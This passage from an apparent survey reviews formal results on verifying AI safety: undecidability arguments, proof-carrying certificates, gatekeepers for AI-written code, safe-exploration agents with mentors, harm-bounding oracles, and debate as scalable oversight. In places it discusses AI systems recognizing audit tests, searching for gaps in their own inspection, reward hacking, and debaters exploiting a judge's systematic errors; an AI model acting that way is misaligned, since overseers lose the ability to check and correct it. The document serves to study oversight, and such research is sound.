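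Brcic and Yampolskiy trace most results of this type to the same kind of self-reference and conclude that these results rule out 100% guarantees. Even that conclusion is too pessimistic for an individual program, because someone may be able to prove it safe.

### Programs that come with a proof

The standard answer to undecidability is that checking every possible program is different from building one program with its proof. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers can still write a sorting program and prove that it works on every list. Agarwal uses sorting as an example of a real guarantee and argues that alignment cannot have one over unlimited inputs. But a sorting program also accepts unlimited inputs, and Rice's theorem applies to it too.

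Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They consider it useless for a superintelligence, which would run on a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. But neither a general-purpose language nor an unlimited range of inputs rules out a proof, since the sorting program has both and can still be proved correct. That program is a few lines long, and "in order" is easy to define. The harder problems with verifying a superintelligence are that nobody has an exact definition of harm, and that training produces billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody designed.

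*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from components proved to have a desired property, using only operations that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems with the property, although it leaves out many others that have it. For example, a simple neural network stops after a fixed number of calculations. Adding a layer increases that number, but the network still always stops.

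If a network always stops and its input has L bits, a checker could in principle decide the question by testing all 2^L inputs. No computer could do this even for a 125-character message, which has 1,000 bits and so allows about 10³⁰¹ inputs.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, which is to run a judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, without a search through possible inputs. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they identify writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

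Agents call a model repeatedly, so the loop may never stop even if each call does, and outputs that look harmless individually may do harm together. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰, which a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach in two weeks. The limit makes it decidable whether the system is safe, but they stress that it does not guarantee safety.

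Some researchers are already attaching proofs to parts of AI systems. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers 22 types of certificate with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. One type concerns how much edits to a text change its numerical representation. Its guarantee depends on a condition that held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. Users can tell when the certificate applies, but it often does not cover the kind of text an attacker might choose.

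### Finite memory, self-modification and time limits

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about their behavior is decidable in principle. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to deployed language models, and relies on NP-hardness for them instead. Useful tools exist despite this hardness. Reluplex and Marabou answer certain questions about bounded networks exactly, but can take exponential time. α-β-CROWN runs in polynomial time and never certifies a false claim, but it covers only a bounded set of inputs.

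Agarwal also calculates how much a fast verifier must miss. In the example where systems differ only in a threshold θ between 0 and 1, a verifier with n queries wrongly rejects aligned systems across an interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). This minimum is 0.05 with nine queries and 0.0005 with 999, so it shrinks steadily as testing increases. Like Agarwal's original argument, the result applies only to a verifier who does not know the standard in advance.

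In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system, although the check may be too slow to use. But a system that modifies itself may turn into any of infinitely many others. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no verifier can confirm every true safety claim that covers all finite machines.

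Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. No algorithm can tell, for every system now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behavior has stopped changing, and he no longer considers such a system general. Adding an AI supervisor does not help, because a capable enough supervisor would need a supervisor too.

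This conclusion is too strong for systems designed to be checked. Suppose a small, fixed checker installs a new version only after verifying a proof that the version is safe and cannot bypass the checker. Every later version is then safe, even if the system's behavior keeps changing. The system has to forgo safe changes that it cannot prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code, which works in a similar way, as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. Developers of verified software already make such a sacrifice when they prove each update correct before releasing it.

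*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper may use any finite set of rules, as long as a machine can check the evidence for each decision in finite time. The results depend on what the rules are meant to enforce.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every safe or compliant program? |
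|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

It is easy to confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running it until the action happens. Confirming that the action will never happen can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is true. When the rule is that a program must not leak secrets, even a violation can be impossible to confirm, because an output that seems to be missing from one run may only be late.

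For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that the rules fail to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rules approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the rules cannot approve it. It therefore searches forever and does no harm.

A time limit of T steps makes all three requirements decidable, but a similar trick shows that checking them can still be slow. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take about T steps on this program, because a faster verdict would leave the program time to make it false. In the worst case, reading the code is no faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

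These failures require programs written to cause them. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that they were not typical. A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, so it does not have to judge every program. For example, a company that needs ten reporting programs can prove those ten safe and refuse everything else.

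Ball and colleagues have used cryptography to derive limits on filters with bounded computing power. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also studies such filters.

### The cost of agreement

People must settle what the system should do before they can verify that it does it. Nayebi asks how much communication it would take to settle this. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible situations, or states. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

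Nayebi proves that some sets of objectives and beliefs require at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. This holds for any method of communicating, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Suppose four people and an AI system have to agree on ten objectives to within 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 10 × 25 × 6.6, or about 1,700 bits, which is roughly 200 characters of text. With a million objectives and 1,000 agents, it is 6.6 × 10¹² bits, or about 830 gigabytes.

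The bound is therefore modest unless M or N is very large. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable because the number of objectives could be as large as the number of possible situations. The theorem assumes ideal agents but the worst possible objectives, so it does not show that human values require that many objectives. Real values overlap a great deal. For example, someone who knows what a community thinks of theft can guess much of what it thinks of fraud. Developers can also choose a small set of objectives, such as Nayebi's five ranked utilities for corrigible agents.

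The matching positive result is an explicit procedure. The agents take turns announcing their expected scores. While they disagree, some announcement will surprise another agent, which can then rule out some states. Eventually the agents can construct a shared starting belief, and from there they follow an agreement procedure that Aaronson published in 2005. The total number of messages is at most on the order of

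MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The same bound holds if each message reports only whether an expected score is high, medium or low. For one broad class of procedures, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to MN²D, and describes the upper bound as tight "up to an additive polynomial term". In the example with five agents and ten objectives, if D is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, MN²D is 250,000 and the additive term is about 8 × 10¹⁵. The procedure shows that agreement is possible, but leaves open whether even a small group could reach it with a reasonable amount of communication.

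Agents with limited computing power may do much worse. If they learn about the world by sampling it, then in the worst case the number of operations they need can grow in proportion to MNe^D. When D is 100, e^D is about 3 × 10⁴³. Rare events cause this difficulty, because an agent needs about 1/p samples to see a state with probability p. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people want, is inevitable when D is large. He recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations.

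The exponential bound is less informative when states resemble one another. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, but programs play it very well after seeing a tiny fraction of them because the positions share patterns. A program can still blunder in an unusual position, so the warning about rare, high-stakes cases applies here too.

Another objection is that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, may already supply most of the necessary information. Thirty trillion tokens (words or parts of words) contain roughly 10¹⁵ bits, about 150 times the lower bound for a million objectives and 1,000 agents. The theorem still holds, because it counts the bits that agents need regardless of where they come from. But its practical conclusion is weaker, because developers collect this text anyway. They would still have to get the model to act on the values they intend,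 out of all those the text describes. The bound does not cover how much extra information this takes, which is an empirical question.

### Safety over a limited period

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi describes a "decidable island" among the undecidable problems. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay safe forever, but a randomized one can efficiently certify that it stays safe for a polynomial number of steps. That might be a few thousand tokens, about as long as a session in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. The auditor can repeat the check as often as necessary and learns only whether a violation occurred, so the model's internals and its users' data stay private.

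This is consistent with the result on time limits, since an auditor who runs the system for the whole period must run all T steps. If about 4,600 randomly chosen runs contain no violation, the auditor can be 99% confident that the probability of a violation is below 0.1% per run. A system that completes a million runs a day could still average up to 1,000 violations a day. The estimate also fails if the system can recognize the tests. Short audits are therefore useful when people can detect and repair a failure, but offer much less protection against harm that is rare and irreversible.

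### Proofs that rule out too much

A simple check on any impossibility argument is to ask whether the same proof would also rule out software or engineering that people already rely on. If it would, the theorem may still be true, but it does not show that safe AI is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to applying this check. They note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that people's confidence in their phones would carry over to a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways that are hard to predict.

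Two preprints from 2025 fail the check badly. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying safety is coNP-complete, as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. Verifying that a chip's circuits always give the right output is just as hard in the worst case, yet Yao notes that engineers have successfully used model checking, an automated method of verifying designs, on hardware and software for decades. Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails elsewhere, which is true of pocket calculators too.

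Yao concludes from these and other arguments that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. One argument is that safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy would have no chance of being safe. The proof covers networks on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small change can make a safe network unsafe. But this shows only that the boundary is thin, and there may be plenty of safe networks away from it. As support, Yao reports that 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing a hazard. This suggests that policies meeting this standard are uncommon, but not that they have measure zero.

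Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes further. A universal approximator is a type of system, such as a neural network, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Many networks do this by joining flat pieces together, and Yao treats every join as a potential catastrophe. By his formula, more than 40% of the inputs to a 100-neuron network are "catastrophically unstable", and the largest safe network would have a complexity of 0.000028, far less than a single neuron.

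But only the slope changes at a join, and the output does not jump. Similarly, an income tax rate changes at each bracket threshold, but earning one more dollar never adds more than a dollar to the tax. Yao then argues that debate, interpretability research and automated verification must all fail because they too require universal approximators. But polynomials are also universal approximators on a bounded range, and engineers routinely use them to calculate sines and logarithms.

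Yao is right that worst cases matter more for a capable AI system with bad goals, because it might look for gaps in its own inspection, which ordinary software does not do. The programs that defeat Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper are rare among random programs, but someone can write one deliberately. A good record on ordinary inputs is therefore weaker evidence for such an AI system than for a calculator. A proof about a particular system does not have this weakness if its assumptions hold, because it also covers the inputs an adversary would choose.

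## Learning agents with proved safety guarantees

A developer can prove a fixed program correct before running it, but the behavior of an agent that learns as it acts depends on an environment nobody has fully described. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and this is dangerous when some errors are irreversible.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of an environment with a trap. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it enters the trap, a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so any rule it follows does badly in at least one of them. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore assume that there are no traps or that the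 environment restarts after each attempt. Several theorems need neither assumption, usually because the agent can ask a trusted person.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that must be asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. This means that an agent's expected future reward must approach the best available from its current position. The standard is lenient because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

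Even so, an agent that meets this standard faces a serious danger if the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer harm itself.

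To see why, suppose the agent gives up on some sequence of actions after 20 attempts, although it keeps getting the chance to try again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the 21st attempt and gives maximal reward forever after it. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. It is not optimal in the second, because it keeps passing up the maximal reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every sequence again and again. If one of them destroys the agent 1% of the time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and this chance falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

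The theorem rules out a goal that researchers had set for learning agents, but an agent can learn without meeting that goal. In another example from the same paper, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while an unfamiliar one gives 0 until some unknown moment, which may never come, and 1 after that. At first there is a 25% chance that the unfamiliar action already gives 1, and trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. An agent that maximizes expected reward then stops trying. It never finds out if the action starts to give 1 at step 200, but accepting this loss is sensible because it avoids reckless experiments.

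### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that avoids causing anything unprecedented. The agent has a list of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. It lets a mentor choose the action instead if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would earn noticeably more, or if every plan is worth 0 in the worst case.

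For an event E that has not yet happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, meaning its probability before the agent sees any evidence. The proof uses an imaginary model that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and c_E is this model's prior probability divided by w. The proof of the exploration theorem also used an imaginary model, but in that one an untried action led to high reward. Until E happens, the true and imaginary models predict the same observations, so no evidence can distinguish them. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the imaginary model in its set. Any plan that would cause E is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

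The evidence could by chance make the true model look unlikely, which would make the imaginary one look unlikely too. But the probability that the true model's posterior ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k, and this bound is where the w in the formula comes from.

Developers need a mentor who will not cause the catastrophe, but they do not need to describe it in advance or even be able to recognize it. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to favor the better action, however pessimistic it is.

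The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the probability of the true model. But it does not raise c_E. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, and describing E takes 100 bits, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰. An agent with a fixed β may therefore avoid simple novelties but fail to avoid complicated ones. It also avoids good novelties, such as the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. Once E has happened, even through the mentor's mistake, the theorem no longer protects against a repeat.

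### Imitating a demonstrator

Imitating a trusted person can be unsafe because one early mistake can lead the imitator into situations the person would never have reached. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a guarantee for an imitator in environments that never restart. Their imitator has a list of policies the demonstrator might be following. It considers a policy only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all more probable ones. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

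Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while another goes each way with probability 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. As the imitator learns, the remaining policies agree more, so it asks less.

The main theorem bounds the probability of any event under the imitator in terms of its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout, so an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, that α is well below that policy's prior probability w, and that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

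However, the event must be extraordinarily unlikely for the bound to be informative. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound after a single step is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰. With the same numbers, the theorem that limits the number of questions gives a limit in the quadrillions.

The method did far better in a small simulation. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients who would quit if the choices looked wrong. It started with about half a million possible policies and asked for help on about 1.5% of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. The method may therefore be much safer than its proof can show, but the evidence for that extra safety is experimental.

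### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's agent has N hypotheses, each a joint guess about the environment and the adviser. From time to time it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, and otherwise lets the adviser act. The adviser must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-run action with at least some small probability. In the two-action example, the agent would delegate once, see which action the adviser takes and rule out the other environment.

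The guarantee bounds regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on average regret to a tenth and requires only about ten times as many delegations to the adviser. The adviser can be mediocre as long as it is safe. But the bound grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, it becomes informative only at horizons of more than 10¹⁸ steps, ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify.

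Kosoy also assumes a finite number of states, but a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states if the agent can measure how similar they are and apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward then approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking for help.

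Progress can be very slow, because the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in which states differ. Reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

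### Bounding the probability of harm

Another approach is to check each action an agent proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a checker with many theories of the world, one of which is true. Trusting whichever theory predicts the most harm would be safe, but it would block almost every action, because some far-fetched theory will predict disaster. The checker therefore considers only plausible theories, which it selects by the same rule as the imitator.

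Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 40% respectively. The average prediction, weighted by each theory's probability, is 0.67%. The checker keeps the first two theories and reports 2% when α = 0.05, but keeps all three and reports 40% when α = 0.005.

The theorem states that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk does not exceed the reported risk for any action at any time. For α = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only if the true theory's prior probability is above 10%. The guarantee holds even if the agent's actions change what data it sees.

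Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails in a simple setting where an agent chose among ten options and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the agent often died. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, which carries no such guarantee.

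The checker may itself be a product of training, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could produce one that systematically understates harm. They propose a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data mostly record what people wrote as claims someone made, not as facts, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that

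P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because there is no direct reason for training to favor those errors.

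If a harmful plan required 50 wrong safety judgments, each with an independent 1% chance, R would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a network that had learned a wrong definition of harm could get all 50 wrong for the same reason. Nobody has measured C or R for a real network, and assuming that their product is small comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or dangers that the data do not reveal.

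### Reasoning without unlimited computing power

A Bayesian agent is usually assumed to know everything that its hypotheses imply, which no real computer could work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including unproved mathematical ones, and improves these probabilities over time.

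*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a stock market to explain the standard its algorithm meets. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. The algorithm sets prices so that, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. It follows that the probabilities become consistent with each other in the limit.

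This is an existence theorem. The algorithm is far too slow to run because it simulates more and more traders and searches by brute force for prices they cannot exploit. The theorem shows that sound reasoning about unproved statements is possible in principle, but it does not guarantee that an agent using these prices as probabilities would act safely.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Result | What the hypotheses must include | Trusted person | Computing power | Guarantee |
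|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | The true world and the mentor's policy | Mentor who avoids catastrophe | Feasible only for very simple sets of models | Probably never the first to cause a given event, and eventually earns at least as much as the mentor |
| Online imitation | The demonstrator's policy | Demonstrator | Grows with the list of policies | Extremely unlikely events stay unlikely |
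| Delegation | The true environment and adviser, on a finite list | Adviser who avoids traps | Feasible for short lists | Close to the best possible reward, with few delegations |
| Asking for help | The mentor's policy, in a learnable class | Mentor | No probabilities over world models needed | Close to the mentor's reward, with ever rarer questions |
| Bound on harm | The true theory | None | Probabilities for all theories | True risk probably never exceeds the reported risk |
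| Trained predictor | No such condition for the bound itself | None | Enough to train the predictor | Training rarely produces a dangerous predictor, if C × R is small |
| Logical induction | No such condition | None | Far too much to run | No efficient trader makes unlimited profits |

### Idealized agents and trained networks

Cohen and Hutter defend their idealized agent by arguing that avoiding catastrophes nobody has specified would be difficult even with unlimited computing power. Once a solution exists, they argue, any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning should make it more practical. In the paper on exploration, Cohen and colleagues add that a theorem limited to small, simple environments would leave open whether the problem disappears as AI advances. They also argue that experiments on safe exploration lack direction if nobody knows which guarantees are possible.

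The main objection is that none of these theorems proves that a trained neural network is safe. A network does not normally keep an explicit list of hypotheses with correct probabilities. The 2026 bound does cover training, but only through two numbers that nobody has measured. Developers also cannot check that the true hypothesis is on a list, as a feasibility proof would require. If it is missing, the hypothesis that best fits the observations may still be wrong about harm.

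Better approximations may not help as much as Cohen and Hutter hope. Practical methods concentrate on probable hypotheses, while the pessimistic agent's safety can depend on a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A group of ten networks would almost certainly not include that hypothesis, even if their average prediction closely matched the ideal one. An agent searching for actions that pass a check may also find actions that the checker wrongly passes. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

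The designs may carry over more easily than the proofs. The paper on imitation describes experiments in which Menda and colleagues (2019) trained a group of imitators and had the system defer to the demonstrator when the imitators disagreed too much. This made the system more robust, but the environments in these experiments could restart after a failure.

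## Debate and amplification with unlimited computing power

A mentor can keep a learning agent safe only on tasks the mentor understands. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people could not judge unaided, such as checking a proof thousands of pages long. In two proposals from 2018, debate and amplification, AI systems help people judge such tasks. Theorems about both show how hard a task people could judge with this help if the AI systems had unlimited computing power.

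### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses. For example, Alice might recommend Alaska for a vacation and Bob might recommend Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The person hears a single line of argument, but each system has a reason to choose the statements that most damage the other's case. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as an empirical question.

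Their theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that never makes a mistake, and it assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In a debate with a polynomial number of statements, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE. If a single AI system instead gives an answer with supporting evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle only questions in NP. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

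### A formula with three variables

The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a statement in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. A small statement of this kind is

there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x or y) and (y ≠ z).

Each variable is 0 or 1, and "x or y" is true if at least one of them is 1. Alice claims that the statement is true and chooses the "there is" variables. Bob claims that it is false and chooses the "for every" variable.

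| Move | Claim that remains |
|---|---|
| Alice sets x = 1 | For every y there is a z such that y ≠ z |
| Bob sets y = 0 | There is a z such that 0 ≠ z |
| Alice sets z = 1 | 0 ≠ 1 |

Each move removes one variable, and the judge checks only the last line. Bob cannot make a true claim false, because a claim about every y also holds for the y he picks. If Alice had started with x = 0, Bob could have won by setting y = 0, which makes "x or y" false. With 100 variables, the judge would read 100 values and check one combination out of about 10³⁰.

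Without Bob, Alice would have to give the judge a complete plan with a reply to every choice Bob might make. If Bob set 50 of the 100 variables, the plan could need about 10¹⁵ replies. A judge who checks a single answer therefore cannot settle as many questions as one who judges a debate.

The same method can settle disputes about very large counts. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

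The transcript shows the judge who won, but it does not prove that the winner was right. Suppose Alice must choose both x and z before Bob chooses y. The statement is then false, because Bob can set y equal to z. But if Alice chooses x = 1 and z = 1 and Bob carelessly sets y = 0, Alice wins with a false claim. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that a person using such a method knows the answer is correct at the optimum, but this is different from being able to verify it. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE.

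"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The debaters had full access to the judge when searching for good moves, so their play was fairly close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes.

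### Why the proof has to relativize

A relativizing proof still holds when every party can query the same oracle. This matters because IP = PSPACE, a theorem from around 1990, seems to make Bob unnecessary. It shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question if the judge asks random follow-up questions.

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and the judge tests the resulting polynomial at values such as x = 5. But suppose checking the statement requires asking a person whether a plan is acceptable, where x = 0 stands for one plan and x = 1 for another. The person can judge either plan, but x = 5 doesn't stand for any plan. Complexity theory treats such a question as a query to an oracle, and with a randomly chosen oracle, a single prover provably cannot reach all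 of PSPACE. The debate proof still works with an oracle, because the debaters only choose 0 or 1 and the judge can ask the oracle about the result.

Relativization therefore makes the theorem relevant to questions that depend on human judgment, for which nobody has a formula. It also explains why debate needs two competing systems. *How to Avoid Debate* develops single-prover methods for this setting because it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able systems, one of them truthful.

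Modeling a person as an oracle still idealizes them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the person's judgments as defining what is correct, so the person cannot be wrong within the model.

### How much the judge has to read

A debate that takes polynomial time may still be too long for a person to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and transcript the judge must look at. They prove that for a question of length n, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough to decide anything that debate can decide efficiently. Conversely, debate can efficiently decide any question that a judge can settle with so few bits. This class of questions is PSPACE plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each question length.

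The proof adds a cross-examination to the end of an ordinary debate. The judge's own reasoning is a circuit of m simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob must point to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. He can always find one if Alice's final result is wrong, and never if all her values are right. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ m bits, and then Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. This comes to about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a trillion.

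No judge can do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could look at fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible readings. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must be at least about log₂ n, which is 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random saves at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs about 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is slightly optimistic, since the number depends on the size of the judge's circuit, but 43 would also be very few. Only the judge's work is reduced this much. Alice may have to write out a trillion values, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Everyone must also know the judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is opaque, as people and language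 models are, or if the debate has to include questions about human values.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Since the judge makes only one check, random errors do not build up. A judge who errs at random 0.1% of the time gets the debate wrong about 0.1% of the time. Systematic errors are much more dangerous because Bob chooses which step the judge checks. If the judge always misjudges a particular 0.1% of a million steps, Bob can beat an honest opponent by choosing any of those 1,000 steps.

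*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests letting Bob overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. The protocol is then safe if people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

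It is unclear which set of questions this fraction should be measured on. People might be wrong on 0.1% of everyday questions but on most of the strange questions that trained debaters would steer them toward. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replies that developers could compare people's answers with those of expert teams who have more time, or could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The first method gives some evidence about ε, but the second only finds the largest value at which the system is still useful, and people's real error rate may be higher than that.

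### Amplification

Debate has AI systems argue about an answer, while amplification has them help a person work it out. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. A person splits the question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risks, gets answers from copies of an AI model, and combines them. The cost question might split again into construction, maintenance and disruption.

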